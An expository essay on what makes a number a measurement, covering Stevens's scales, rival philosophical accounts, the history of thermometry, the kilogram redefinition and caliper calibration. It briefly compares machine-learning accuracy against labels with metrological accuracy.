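# Measurement in science and machine learning: how quantities are defined, calibrated and validated, and when an algorithm's score counts as a measurement

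## What does a measurement claim beyond a number?

Measurement is the practice of finding out the value of a quantity, such as the length of a rod or a child's reading ability, by interacting with the thing that has it. Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, work mostly at standards laboratories, where they maintain units, compare instruments and estimate how far off a result may be. Philosophers ask what makes measurement possible, and after a century and a half they still have no agreed definition of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, an entry by the philosopher Eran Tal, reports little consensus even about which sorts of things people can measure. This disagreement now has practical consequences, because courts and aid agencies act on numbers labelled "risk" or "poverty" that come from machine-learning models, programs that derive a rule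 from examples. Whether those numbers are measurements of risk or poverty depends partly on how measurement is defined.

### From a reading to a claim

A person steps on a bathroom scale and the display shows 70.4. That number is an *indication*, the final state of an instrument once the procedure has run. A pointer position and a pencil mark on a questionnaire are also indications. The person wants a claim about their own body, which is the *measurement outcome*. Unlike an indication, an outcome can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the form of a complete outcome: the mass of an object is "20±1 grams with a probability of 68%". It specifies an object, a quantity, a value with a unit, a margin, and a degree of confidence that the mass lies within the margin. (If the possible values follow a bell curve, 68% corresponds to a margin of one standard deviation, the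 usual measure of spread, on either side of the value.)

Getting from the indication to the outcome takes assumptions, even with a bathroom scale. The scale's sensor responds to the force of the feet pressing down. To convert that force to mass, the manufacturer has to assume a strength of gravity, which differs by about half a percent between the equator and the poles, or about 350 grams for a 70-kilogram person. The manufacturer also assumes a hard, level floor and a sensor that has not drifted since it left the factory. If one of these assumptions changes, the same 70.4 supports a different outcome. Much of the link between indication and outcome comes from instrument calibration, which models how an instrument's readings depend on values already known.

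Metrologists have a precise vocabulary, set out in the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), which eight international organizations publish through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The *Thesaurus* page from India's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) gathers the definitions of the third edition. A *quantity* is a property with a magnitude that people can express as a number and a reference. The reference is usually a *unit*, a particular quantity, such as the kilogram, that people have agreed to use for comparing others of the same kind.

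The *measurand* is the quantity someone intends to measure, which may differ from the quantity the instrument measures. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand* gives the example of a steel rod in a room at 23 °C when the measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C. The rod is longer at 23 °C, by roughly 0.04 millimeters per meter, so someone has to correct for the expansion. Similarly, someone who wants the mass of their body alone has to correct a bathroom scale's reading for clothes and breakfast, though few people decide which mass they mean.

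*Measurement error* is the measured value minus a reference value. Suppose the person steps on the scale five times and sees 70.2, 70.5, 70.4, 70.3 and 70.6, while a well-maintained hospital scale gives 72.0. The five readings differ because of *random error*, which varies unpredictably between repetitions and shrinks with averaging. Their average, 70.4, is still 1.6 kilograms below the hospital's figure because of *systematic error*, which stays constant or changes predictably. Repeating the weighing on the same scale would neither remove this error nor reveal it. *Precision* is how close repeated results are to one another, and *accuracy* is how close a result is to the true value of the measurand. This bathroom scale is fairly precise but not very accurate.

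### Which arithmetic the numbers allow

Anyone who reports a measurement also claims that certain relations among the numbers hold among the things measured. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into four types, according to how one can change all the numbers at once without losing information about the objects.

| Scale | Example | Changes that lose nothing | What the numbers convey |
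|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | blood groups coded 1 to 4 | any one-to-one swap of codes | same or different |
| Ordinal | Mohs hardness of minerals, 1 to 10 | any change that keeps the order | more or less |
| Interval | Celsius, Fahrenheit | *x* becomes *ax* + *b*, with *a* above zero | how differences compare |
| Ratio | kelvins, kilograms, meters | *x* becomes *ax*, with *a* above zero | how many times as much |

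Temperature shows how the test works. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, even though 60 is twice 30. Converting to Fahrenheit loses no information, yet the temperatures become 140 and 86, whose ratio is about 1.6. The ratio changes because the two scales put zero at different, arbitrary points. Comparisons between differences don't depend on the zero point. The step from 0 to 30 °C equals the step from 30 to 60 °C, and both are 54 degrees in Fahrenheit. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the two objects are at about 333 and 303, so the hotter one has a temperature about 10% higher.

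Comparing averages can mislead when the scale is ordinal, because only the order of the values is meaningful. Suppose people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7. One pair of respondents answers 1 and 7, for an average of 4, and another answers 3 and 4, for an average of 3.5. The step from 6 to 7 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4, so a researcher could just as well recode 7 as 5, and 5 and 6 as values between 4 and 5, such as 4.3 and 4.6. The answers keep their order, but the first pair now averages 3, which is lower than the second pair's 3.5. Anyone who reports that the first pair agrees more has assumed, knowingly or not, an interval scale, on which the steps are equal.

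Stevens then defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events "according to rules", and held that any consistent, non-random assignment qualifies in the broad sense. The physicist Norman Campbell and others objected that merely sorting or ranking things does not justify using numbers. Their objection looks stronger now, because a computer program is a rule. On Stevens's broad definition, nearly every score that a program computes is a measurement of something, so we can no longer use the word to distinguish good scores from bad ones.

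### Rival accounts

The *representational theory of measurement*, which Patrick Suppes, R. Duncan Luce and others developed from the 1950s on, gives the strictest account of what justifies assigning numbers to things. Without using any numbers, one can lay rods side by side to see which is longer, and join them end to end. If the results obey certain axioms, such as that *a* is longer than *c* whenever *a* is longer than *b* and *b* is longer than *c*, one can prove that the rods can be assigned numbers so that longer rods get larger numbers and two joined rods get the sum of their separate numbers. One can also prove that any other assignment with these features is the first one multiplied by a constant, as a length in inches is the length in centimeters divided by 2.54. The theory thus proves from the axioms that length has a ratio scale, which Stevens had presented as a classification.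 On this account, to measure is to construct such a mapping from relations among things to relations among numbers. This doesn't require joining things end to end, which nobody can do with temperatures or feelings. Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that it can be enough to observe how two attributes jointly affect a third, as temperature and pressure affect the volume of a gas, provided the ordering of the joint effects meets certain conditions.

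*Operationalism* is a view about what quantity words mean. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, length measured by ruler and length measured by timed light pulses are strictly two concepts, though Bridgman allowed one name for both as long as the results agree within experimental error. The idea remained popular in psychology for a long time because it let psychologists talk about the mind without speculating about it. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) lists the difficulties that turned most philosophers away from operationalism. The first, and probably the worst, is that it makes every procedure automatically reliable. If "weight" just means what this bathroom scale displays, the scale cannot be wrong. Conventionalism, a milder view, holds only that some choices of standard,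 such as which fluid to put in a thermometer, rest on agreement and not on a fact about nature.

*Realists* say that a measurement estimates a property or relation that exists independently of whether or how anyone measures it. Their best argument is that scientists talk about error and laboratories spend money to reduce it, which is hard to explain if there is no true value for a result to differ from. Realism also explains why a ruler and a laser usually agree, since both respond to the same length. But it is better at explaining what error is than at helping scientists find it, because nobody can look up the true value to compare with the result.

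The *model-based account*, defended by Tal, Luca Mari, Marcel Boumans and others, developed from observing what metrologists do. It divides a measurement into two levels. At the first, an object, an instrument and an environment interact to produce an indication. At the second, people represent that interaction with a model, a simplified description that includes the measurand as a parameter, and infer which values of the parameter fit the indications. The length of the steel rod is inferred this way, using an equation for thermal expansion. Proponents require two kinds of coherence. The model has to agree with background theory about the quantity, which gives reason to think the intended quantity is being measured. Outcomes from different instruments, environments and models also have to agree with one another, which gives reason to attribute the result to the object rather than to a quirk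 of one device.

These accounts address partly different questions. The representational theory is about the mathematics of scales, operationalism is about meaning, realism is about what exists, and the model-based account is about how people come to know a quantity's value. Another group of theorists treats an instrument as a communication channel and asks how much a reading narrows down the possible states of the object. Because the questions differ, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the perspectives consistent in principle. One can hold, for example, that length is real, that it has a ratio scale, and that people learn particular lengths through models. But an operationalist who says there is no fact about which of two procedures measures a quantity correctly contradicts the realist.

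Tal's main complaint about the representational theory is that its proponents equated measurement with assigning numbers or building scales, and so neglected accuracy, precision, error, uncertainty and calibration. Some were open about this. Tal quotes the measurement theorist Fred Roberts, who wrote in 1979, "We are not interested in a measuring apparatus". This is a large omission for the person in the bathroom, because the theorems establish that masses can have a ratio scale but not whether this scale, on this floor, reads 1.6 kilograms low.

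Tal argues that foundations and applications depend on each other, though a defender can reply that they are separate jobs. An example supports Tal. Suppose someone who cannot see differences under half a millimeter compares three rods of 100.0, 100.4 and 100.8 millimeters. The first rod looks equal to the second, and the second to the third, but the first and third look different. Real comparisons like these break the axiom that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Before the theorems apply, someone has to decide that the observer's eyesight caused the discrepancy and clean up the data, and that decision is already a judgment about error.

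### The official definition

Metrologists have settled on their own definition. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement* defines measurement as the process of "experimentally obtaining one or more quantity values" that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity. The word "reasonably" is an important restriction, as is a note adding that measurement presupposes a description of the quantity suited to the intended use, a procedure, and a calibrated measuring system. Stevens's definition required none of these. A 2013 annotation extends "experimentally" to the use of models and calculations based on theory. The committee excludes nominal properties, such as blood group, but includes rankings.

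The minutes of the JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), held on January 23, record a decision to send a final draft of the VIM's fourth edition to the member organizations, with six months to vote. SIST's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a listing by the Slovenian standards institute, marks the draft as unpublished and gives April 21 to July 14, 2026 as the voting period at the International Organization for Standardization. The draft keeps the existing definition of "measurement" but adds a chapter on nominal properties, which uses the word "examination" for finding out which class a thing belongs to. Sorting photographs into cats and dogs, for example, is examination rather than measurement under these definitions.

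The main disagreement was over how to define uncertainty. The third edition, in JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.26 measurement uncertainty*, defines it as a non-negative number that characterizes the spread of the values attributed to the measurand. Some members wanted to define it instead as the "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". At a webinar in July 2025, about 450 people gave their opinion, and two-thirds favored the change, though half also asked for more justification. The two working groups could not agree, and the old definition stayed in the draft.

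### The vocabulary of supervised learning

The same minutes mention a November 2025 workshop on artificial intelligence, where one of the JCGM's working groups concluded that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology. They do need one, because the two fields use some of the same words for different things.

In *supervised machine learning*, a program fits a rule to examples that already have recorded answers. Suppose a research group wants to know how many newspaper articles are hostile to immigrants, and has paid readers to mark 10,000 of them as hostile or not. The text of each article is the *input*, and the reader's mark is the *label*. The *target variable* is whether the article really is hostile, which may differ from the label. The group sets aside 2,000 articles and uses the other 8,000 for *training*. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters.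 An algorithm runs the articles through the formula, compares each output with the label, adjusts the parameters to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this until further adjustments barely reduce it. The output is typically a score between 0 and 1, and a cutoff, say 0.5, turns the score into a yes or a no.

A model with enough parameters can memorize the labels on its training articles, including the readers' mistakes, so matching those labels proves little. The group therefore tests the model on the 2,000 articles it held back, called the *test set*. If the model's output matches the label for 1,800 of them, its *accuracy* is 90%. (When the labels are numbers, such as incomes, researchers instead report the typical difference between output and label.) A good result is evidence that the model will also match readers' labels on new articles, provided those articles resemble the old ones and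 similar readers would label them.

Accuracy in this sense is agreement with labels. Metrologists use the word to mean closeness to a true value, and JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.13 measurement accuracy* notes that no established method exists for putting a number on it. The two senses diverge when the labels contain a systematic error. If the readers regularly mistook sarcasm for hostility, a model that made the same mistake would score higher on the test set than one that classified sarcasm correctly.

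## How can a quantity be defined before anyone can measure it?

Choosing a good thermometer requires knowing how its fluid expands as it gets hotter. If mercury expands by the same amount for every degree, then equally spaced marks along the tube stand for equal steps of temperature. But finding out whether mercury expands evenly means comparing its volume with its temperature, which already takes a good thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang named this circularity the *problem of nomic measurement* in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), a history of thermometry ("nomic" means having to do with laws). New York University's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, give the general form. People want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature, that they cannot observe directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.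 The inference needs a law, X = f(Y), and nobody can test that law without knowing values of both Y and X.

Philosophers also call this the *problem of coordination*, because it concerns how the terms in a theory get linked to procedures in the world. In *The Problem of Coordination*, a 2008 chapter, Bas van Fraassen holds that nobody can answer the questions of what counts as a measurement of a quantity and what that quantity is independently of each other. People did learn to measure temperature, but it took them about two centuries, and they never had a starting point that was free of assumptions.

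### Fixed points

People could tell hotter from colder long before they could say by how much. A *thermoscope*, a tube in which a fluid moves when it warms up, only puts temperatures in order, so its scale is ordinal in Stevens's sense. A thermometer also registers the size of the differences between them. Sherry (2011) credits the work of the chemist Joseph Black, around 1760, with making it possible to distinguish the two instruments.

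A thermometer needs *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature, so that different makers' scales agree. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) recounts how much trouble the boiling point of water caused, even though freezing and boiling water look like obvious choices. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, the boiling points marked on even the best ones differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Air pressure explained part of this, but how the water boiled seemed to matter too. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air and find the true boiling point. Bubbles need somewhere to start, which air and dust provide, so his purified water reached 112.2 °C at normal pressure and then boiled explosively.

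The steam above the water stayed at a steadier temperature than the water itself, provided the pressure was standard. Chang concludes that "if defensible fixed points do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured." Anyone can check a fixed point without a scale. If the mercury returns to the same scratch on the glass each time, either the steam is always equally hot or, much less likely, the steam and the mercury both vary in ways that happen to cancel.

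### Which fluid is right?

Two fixed points leave open everything between them. Suppose a maker fills one tube with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water, marks 0 and 100 on each, and divides the distance into a hundred equal parts. NYU gives these readings from Chang's book for the three thermometers in the same surroundings:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
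| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

De Luc tried to find the best thermometer fluid by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He reasoned that the mixture's temperature should be halfway between the two, so the best thermometer would be the one that read closest to halfway. On his scale, which ran from 0 to 80, halfway was 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury.

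De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton objected in 1808 that nobody had established this. Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while that of another critic, René-Just Haüy, implied that they were cooler. Modern tables support De Luc's assumption, since the heat that water needs per degree varies by only about 1% between freezing and boiling. But compiling those tables required better thermometers than De Luc's.

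In results from 1847, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, a condition known as *comparability*. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354.0 and one made of crystal read 360.5, because the glass expands as well as the mercury, and different glasses expand differently. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. Regnault filled two with air at different densities, heated them to about 340 °C, and never found them more than 0.3 degrees apart.

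This test needs no theory of heat, but it assumes that a real property has only one value in a given situation, which no experiment can prove. The test is also quite weak, because a batch of thermometers with their needles stuck at 20 would pass it. Two types of thermometer might also each pass while disagreeing with each other, and comparability could not then decide between them. Regnault did find differences between gases. Near 320 °C, a thermometer filled with another gas read almost 3 degrees lower than one filled with air.

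He even used mercury thermometers inside the apparatus he used to discredit them, to measure the air temperature in thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this on the grounds that the tubes held little air, so an error there hardly affected the result, and that mercury and air thermometers agreed well at moderate temperatures.

### Kelvin's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance, even air. He found one in the theory of heat engines. An engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work, and passes the rest to something cold. Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that the most work an engine can do with a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whether it runs on steam or air.

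Thomson's first scale, from 1848, made every degree worth the same amount of work. After James Joule's experiments on converting work into heat, Thomson revised the theory and by 1854 had a different scale, which physicists still use. On it, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in to the heat it gives up:

*T*(hot) / *T*(cold) = *Q*(in) / *Q*(out)

An engine can therefore turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot) of the heat it receives into work. Between boiling water at 373 kelvins and freezing water at 273, this limit is about 27%.

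Neither of Thomson's scales is defined by the properties of a particular substance, and both put all bodies in the same order from cold to hot. But in modern terms, the 1848 scale is the logarithm of the later one, so the step from 100 to 200 kelvins is the same size on the 1848 scale as the step from 200 to 400. Thomson preferred the later scale partly because it agreed closely with air thermometers.

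Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson still had to connect the scale to an instrument. An *ideal gas*, whose pressure times volume is exactly proportional to absolute temperature, would make a perfect thermometer, and real gases at low pressure come close. To find out how close, Thomson and Joule forced gases through a porous plug. An ideal gas would come out as warm as it went in. Air came out slightly cooler, and they could measure the drop with ordinary thermometers and use it to work out a correction for the air thermometer.

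### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. People have to start from knowledge they have not justified, and they use it to reach results that then correct it. People first trusted thermoscopes because the readings mostly agreed with what their hands felt, but later they trusted the instrument over the hand. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the hands feel different temperatures, but people accept that the water has only one. Similarly, the boiling point of water was first defined as 100 °C, but people now measure it, and at standard pressure it is about 99.97 °C.

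Because no step in this process is proved, much depends on whether different methods agree. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury, which a mercury thermometer can't do. He used a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces an electric current when heated or cooled, after checking it against an air thermometer. According to NYU, it gave −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers all came within half a degree of that. Chang rightly calls this agreement impressive. Yet the modern value is −38.8 °C, so all of Pouillet's methods were wrong by more than a degree in the same direction. Their agreement was good evidence that they were responding to the same quantity, but a poor guide to the size of their error.

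### Did scientists discover the scale or agree on it?

Conventionalists answer the coordination problem by denying that there is anything to discover. Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that no fact settles which fluid expands most evenly, because "equal steps of temperature" has no meaning until people choose a standard fluid. Henri Poincaré said something similar about equal stretches of time. Hans Reichenbach regarded the statement "a measuring rod retains its length when transported" as a rule for using the word "length", neither true nor false, because no one could detect a force that stretched all objects equally as they moved.

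Thomson's two scales give this view some support. Both respect every fact about which body is hotter, and choosing between them was partly a matter of convenience. But some conventions would fail, such as defining temperature by the height of a column of water. Water is densest near 4 °C, so as it warms from freezing, the column first falls and then rises, returning to the zero mark at around 8 °C. Melting ice and a bath at 8 °C would then have the same temperature by convention, yet heat would flow from the bath to the ice when they touched. People can agree to change the size of the degrees, but if they change the order of temperatures, temperature no longer predicts which way heat flows.

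The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the historical objection that scientists choose standards on empirical grounds and later replace them with ones they consider more accurate, which would be odd if the choice were arbitrary. A more sophisticated conventionalist can reply that people should choose whichever standard makes the laws of physics simplest, and change it when they learn more physics. That reply seems to me hard to dismiss, and a conventionalist who followed it would make nearly all the same decisions as a realist.

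Van Fraassen suggests looking at the history from two positions. *From above*, with today's physics, the problem looks easy. Thermodynamics specifies what temperature is, and physicists can explain that alcohol reads 44 when mercury reads 50 because alcohol expands more per degree as it warms, so it covers less than half the distance in the first half of the range. The view *from within* is Regnault's. He had no such theory, but he could say that air thermometers agreed with one another better than mercury ones did, which was a reason to use them. From either position, the theory and the instruments fit together better over time, and their dependence on each other looks viciously circular only to someone who insists on starting with no presuppositions.

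The view from above can't justify the whole process by itself, since physicists tested thermodynamics with thermometers. Some philosophers think Chang and van Fraassen give up too much. Isaac, in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, argues that one can accept these feedback loops and still be a kind of realist about measurement. Thalos (2023), in *The Logic of Measurement*, distinguishes finding a room's temperature from showing that temperature can be measured on a given scale at all. Thalos calls the second task *certification* and argues that people can do it with the representational theory of measurement and without any theory of heat, for instance by studying how pressure and volume trade off in their effect on temperature.

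This is plausible for the claim that temperature has more structure than an order, but it does not determine a single scale. For an ideal gas, Thomson's earlier and later scales both fit the same trade-offs between pressure and volume. Multiplying pressure by volume gives the later scale, and adding their logarithms gives the earlier one, up to the choice of unit and zero.

### The kilogram before and after 2019

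The definition of a unit differs from its *realization*, a physical object or procedure that approximately satisfies the definition. For the kilogram, the two nearly coincided from 1889 until 2019, because the unit was defined as the mass of one particular platinum-iridium cylinder near Paris. The cylinder's mass was therefore exactly one kilogram, even if the cylinder gained or lost material. Around 1990, metrologists compared it with its official copies and found that, over a century, most of them had drifted by roughly 50 micrograms relative to it. By definition the copies had gained mass, even if the cylinder had actually lost some.

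Since 2019, the kilogram has been the unit of mass that makes the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, exactly 6.62607015×10⁻³⁴ kg m² s⁻¹. Atomic clocks and the speed of light determine the second and the meter, so fixing this number fixes the kilogram. The definition is exact and doesn't depend on a particular object, but metrologists still need a way to use it to determine the mass of a piece of metal.

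One way is a *Kibble balance*. The operator places a mass *m* on a balance connected to a coil of wire in a magnetic field, and adjusts the current *I* until the magnetic force holds the mass up. Then *mg* = *BLI*, where *g* is the local strength of gravity and *BL* stands for the field strength times the length of the wire. *BL* is difficult to measure accurately, so the operator gets rid of it. With the mass removed, the operator moves the coil through the field at speed *v* and measures the voltage it generates, *U* = *BLv*. Combining the two equations gives

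*m* = *UI* / (*gv*)

Two quantum effects tie voltage and electrical resistance to fundamental constants. When metrologists use these effects to measure the voltage *U* and the current *I*, the product *UI* equals the Planck constant multiplied by frequencies and pure numbers, and everything else is in meters and seconds.

Another way is to count atoms. Metrologists polish a crystal of very pure silicon into a nearly perfect sphere, about 94 millimeters across. They measure its volume and the spacing of its atoms, and calculate that it contains about 2.15×10²⁵ atoms. To get the sphere's mass, they multiply this number by the mass of one silicon atom, which other experiments give in terms of the Planck constant, and correct for the thin layer of oxide on the surface.

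Either realization can be wrong, unlike the old cylinder. Different laboratories' realizations initially disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties allowed, and in 2021 metrologists began working from an agreed average, the "consensus value". Redefining the kilogram was also an iteration in Chang's sense. Before 2019, physicists measured the Planck constant by putting a mass known from the cylinder on a Kibble balance. Once different methods agreed closely enough, physicists fixed the constant at the measured value and used the same balance to measure masses.

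### When do two procedures measure the same quantity?

A Kibble balance and a silicon sphere can check each other only if both measure mass. When two procedures disagree, the disagreement can be interpreted as a sign that at least one is inaccurate or that they measure different quantities. Tal argues that no possible evidence can by itself determine which interpretation is right, because an undiscovered systematic error might explain the disagreement. Agreement does not prove that the procedures measure the same quantity either, since an error might be hiding a real difference.

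Tal's solution is to judge the procedures together with the models used to interpret them. He applies the two kinds of coherence that the model-based account requires of any measurement. First, the models must represent both procedures as measuring the same quantity, in a way that fits background theory. Second, the corrected outcomes must agree within their uncertainties.

Sometimes a supposed quantity turns out not to exist, or to be two quantities. Van Fraassen, in *Let's Take the Metaphysical Bull by the Horns*, gives the example of the duration of a rocket's flight. In classical physics, good clocks anywhere should agree on it. Einstein's theory implies that clocks in relative motion will disagree, however well made, and van Fraassen concludes that duration as classical physics conceived it is not a real quantity. *The Problem of Coordination* (2025), a paper on temperature, notes that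 the readings of early air thermometers turned out to depend on atmospheric pressure as well as temperature. The uncorrected readings therefore mix two quantities, but someone with a barometer and a model of how the air responds to pressure can use the same tube to measure temperature.

The mercury and alcohol thermometers' readings of 50 and 44 in the same bath are only indications, so they don't yet contradict each other. If both makers assume even expansion and claim to be accurate to within 1 degree, the outcomes are 50 ± 1 and 44 ± 1, which fail the consistency test. A better model of the alcohol thermometer, in which alcohol expands more per degree as it warms, converts the reading of 44 to about 50. This model also fits what physicists know about liquids. Both tests are now satisfied, so the two thermometers measure one quantity rather than a separate "mercury temperature" and "alcohol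 temperature".

Anyone can draw a curve that converts an alcohol thermometer's readings of 22, 44 and 70 to a mercury thermometer's 25, 50 and 75. The corrected thermometer will then match the mercury one at those points no matter what it measures. The agreement begins to count as evidence when the same curve works in baths that weren't used to draw it, and for other thermometers filled with the same alcohol. No curve can correct a water thermometer between 0 and 8 °C, because its column stands at the same height at two different temperatures.

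## How does calibration turn a reading into a measurement?

The curve that converts a reading of 44 on an alcohol thermometer into 50 is a simple instrument calibration. Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine describes calibration as the process that turns a temperature sensor into a measuring instrument.

The VIM defines calibration in two steps. The first establishes how readings relate to known values, and the second uses that relation to obtain a result from a reading. *Metrology part 1* points out that calibration, strictly speaking, is only a comparison and does not change the device. Turning the knob on a bathroom scale until the empty scale shows zero is *adjustment*. It changes how the readings depend on mass, so any earlier calibration no longer applies.

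In *Calibration*, Tal (2017) argues that calibration is a modelling activity from start to finish. People build a model of the whole measurement process, derive predictions from it and test them. In *forward calibration*, they model the readings as a function of known reference values and anything else that affects the instrument. In *backward calibration*, they use that model to infer an unknown value from a new reading. The outcome is the range of values that lets the model best predict the readings and best agree with models of other measurements.

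### A caliper and three blocks

Tal illustrates this with a caliper, a pair of sliding jaws with a scale that shows how far apart they are. The reference values come from *gauge blocks*, hard blocks with two flat, parallel faces a known distance apart. The following numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

A technician closes the jaws on steel blocks of 10, 20 and 30 mm, and the caliper reads 10.03, 20.05 and 30.07. These readings lie on a straight line:

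reading = 1.002 × length + 0.01

The 0.01 is an offset, the reading the caliper would give with its jaws shut. The 1.002 means that its scale counts 0.2% too many millimeters. This equation completes the forward calibration. (Adjusting a machine-learning model until its outputs match the labels resembles this step, and Dethier (2022), in *Calibrating Statistical Tools*, describes climate scientists' revisions of their statistical models as a kind of calibration. *Probability calibration*, which concerns whether events happen as often as a model predicts, is a different idea.)

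Next, the technician measures a part of unknown length and reads 25.06. The handbook of NIST, the US standards laboratory, describes the backward step: set the new reading equal to the fitted function and solve for the unknown value. Here,

length = (25.06 − 0.01) / 1.002 = 25.00 mm

The step works only if each reading corresponds to a single length, the condition that a water thermometer fails near freezing.

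This caliper would read 150.31 mm on a 150 mm block, an error of 0.31 mm. The permitted error at that length is 0.02 mm in an example that the tool supplier MSC Direct reproduces from a US standard. But someone who has calibrated the inaccurate caliper can still get good results from it.

Two blocks are enough to fix a straight line, so the third tests whether the caliper's readings follow that line. The test is weak, because if the scale had a slight ripple that repeated every 10 mm, the readings would fit the line at all three blocks but miss it at 25 mm. The technician assumes a straight line partly because they know how manufacturers make scales, and could check the assumption with a 25 mm block.

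### When the conditions change

Backward calibration assumes that the caliper responds to the part as it responded to the blocks. But the part may be warmer than the blocks were, or round, or soft enough for the jaws to squeeze. The main worry about calibration is that it holds only in conditions like those in which it was done. The philosophy blog Elucidations gives the example of taking a ruler somewhere 20 °C hotter than where it was first compared with another ruler. The ruler expands there, as the steel rod did at 23 °C.

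One approach is to calibrate an instrument under the conditions in which it will be used. Quality Magazine recommends using cylinders to calibrate a caliper that will mostly measure diameters, and checking it at several positions along the jaws. If the jaws have worn hollow in one place, a flat block can span the hollow while a thin cylinder sinks into it. Calibrating with flat blocks would then miss the error that the wear causes in diameter measurements.

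When the conditions will vary, metrologists add them to the model. Suppose that the technician calibrated the caliper at 20 °C, that the workshop is now at 30 °C, and that the measurand is the part's length at 20 °C. The part has expanded, but so has the caliper's steel scale, and a stretched scale counts fewer millimeters. The forward model becomes

reading = 1.002 × *L* × [1 + (*a* − *c*)(*t* − 20)] + 0.01

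where *L* is the part's length at 20 °C, *t* is the temperature of both the part and the caliper, and *a* and *c* are the fractions by which the part and the scale expand per degree. If the part is also steel, *a* equals *c* and the correction vanishes. If it is nylon, which expands by about 90 millionths per degree against 12 millionths for steel, the bracket equals 1.00078. The same reading of 25.06 then gives

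*L* = 25.00 / 1.00078 = 24.98 mm

The caliper gives the same reading for a steel part and a nylon part in the same room, but the steel part is 25.00 mm long and the nylon part is 24.98 mm long.

### Black boxes and white boxes

The technician's first equation treated the caliper as a *black box*, a unit that takes in a length and puts out a number. The technician could fit it without explaining where the 1.002 came from. *Notes on A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement* (Venner, 2022), which comments on another of Tal's papers, explains that a *white-box* model represents the instrument as a set of modules. Each module has its own equation, so people can calculate what happens when one of them changes. The temperature correction is a step toward a white-box model. The technician could not have derived it from three readings at 20 °C, because readings at a single temperature don't show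 how steel or nylon expands.

A caliper's jaws hold the part some distance from the scale, and the sliding jaw can tilt slightly. The University of Florida course page *Precision Metrology* gives the resulting error as *h* tan *θ*, where *h* is the distance from the scale and *θ* is the angle of tilt. With a tilt of 0.02 degrees, the error is about 0.010 mm for a part held 30 mm from the scale and 0.003 mm for one held 10 mm away. A black-box calibration with every block held at the same distance from the scale would absorb this error into the offset, so the correction would be wrong for a part held at a different distance. The white-box model implies that users should hold parts close to the scale.

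A clock calibrated on the ground gains about 38 millionths of a second per day in a GPS satellite's orbit, mostly because gravity is weaker there. Light travels about 11 kilometers in that time, so uncorrected clocks would soon make GPS useless for navigation. Engineers calculated the gain from the theory of relativity and, before launch, set the clocks to run slightly slow. In 1977 they tested the calculation by leaving the clock on a trial satellite uncorrected for about 20 days. The rate at which it gained time was within about 1% of the prediction.

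A black-box calibration accounts even for unknown influences, as long as they stay constant, but it cannot be used to predict what happens under new conditions. A white-box model can be, but it includes only the influences that someone put into it. Metrologists therefore usually combine the two, calculating what they can and checking the result against references.

With white-box modelling, metrologists can also calibrate an instrument, such as a Kibble balance, when no better one exists. They calculate how much a tilted coil or an error in the value used for local gravity would change the result, then correct for these effects or allow for them. Tal concludes that, contrary to the common view, calibration does not require measurement standards, although standards help keep large networks of instruments in agreement.

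### Is the caliper accurate?

Tal attributes accuracy to the inference someone makes from a reading, although people ordinarily describe the instrument itself as accurate or inaccurate. The two parts at 30 °C illustrate his view. An engineer who applies the original equation to both gets the steel part right but the nylon part wrong by 0.02 mm, while one who includes the expansion terms gets both right. Both engineers use the same caliper and readings, so the difference in accuracy can't come from the caliper. *The evaluation of measurement uncertainties and its epistemological ramifications* (De Courtenay and Grégis, 2017) takes a related view, treating accuracy as the reliability of a process of correction.

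Manufacturers advertise the accuracy of devices, and a buyer would be foolish to ignore it. A specification like "within 0.02 mm" can be read as shorthand for one inference, in which the user takes the reading at face value under stated conditions. In the MSC Direct example, those conditions include a temperature of 20 ± 2 °C during calibration. The shorthand is useful because most users do take readings at face value.

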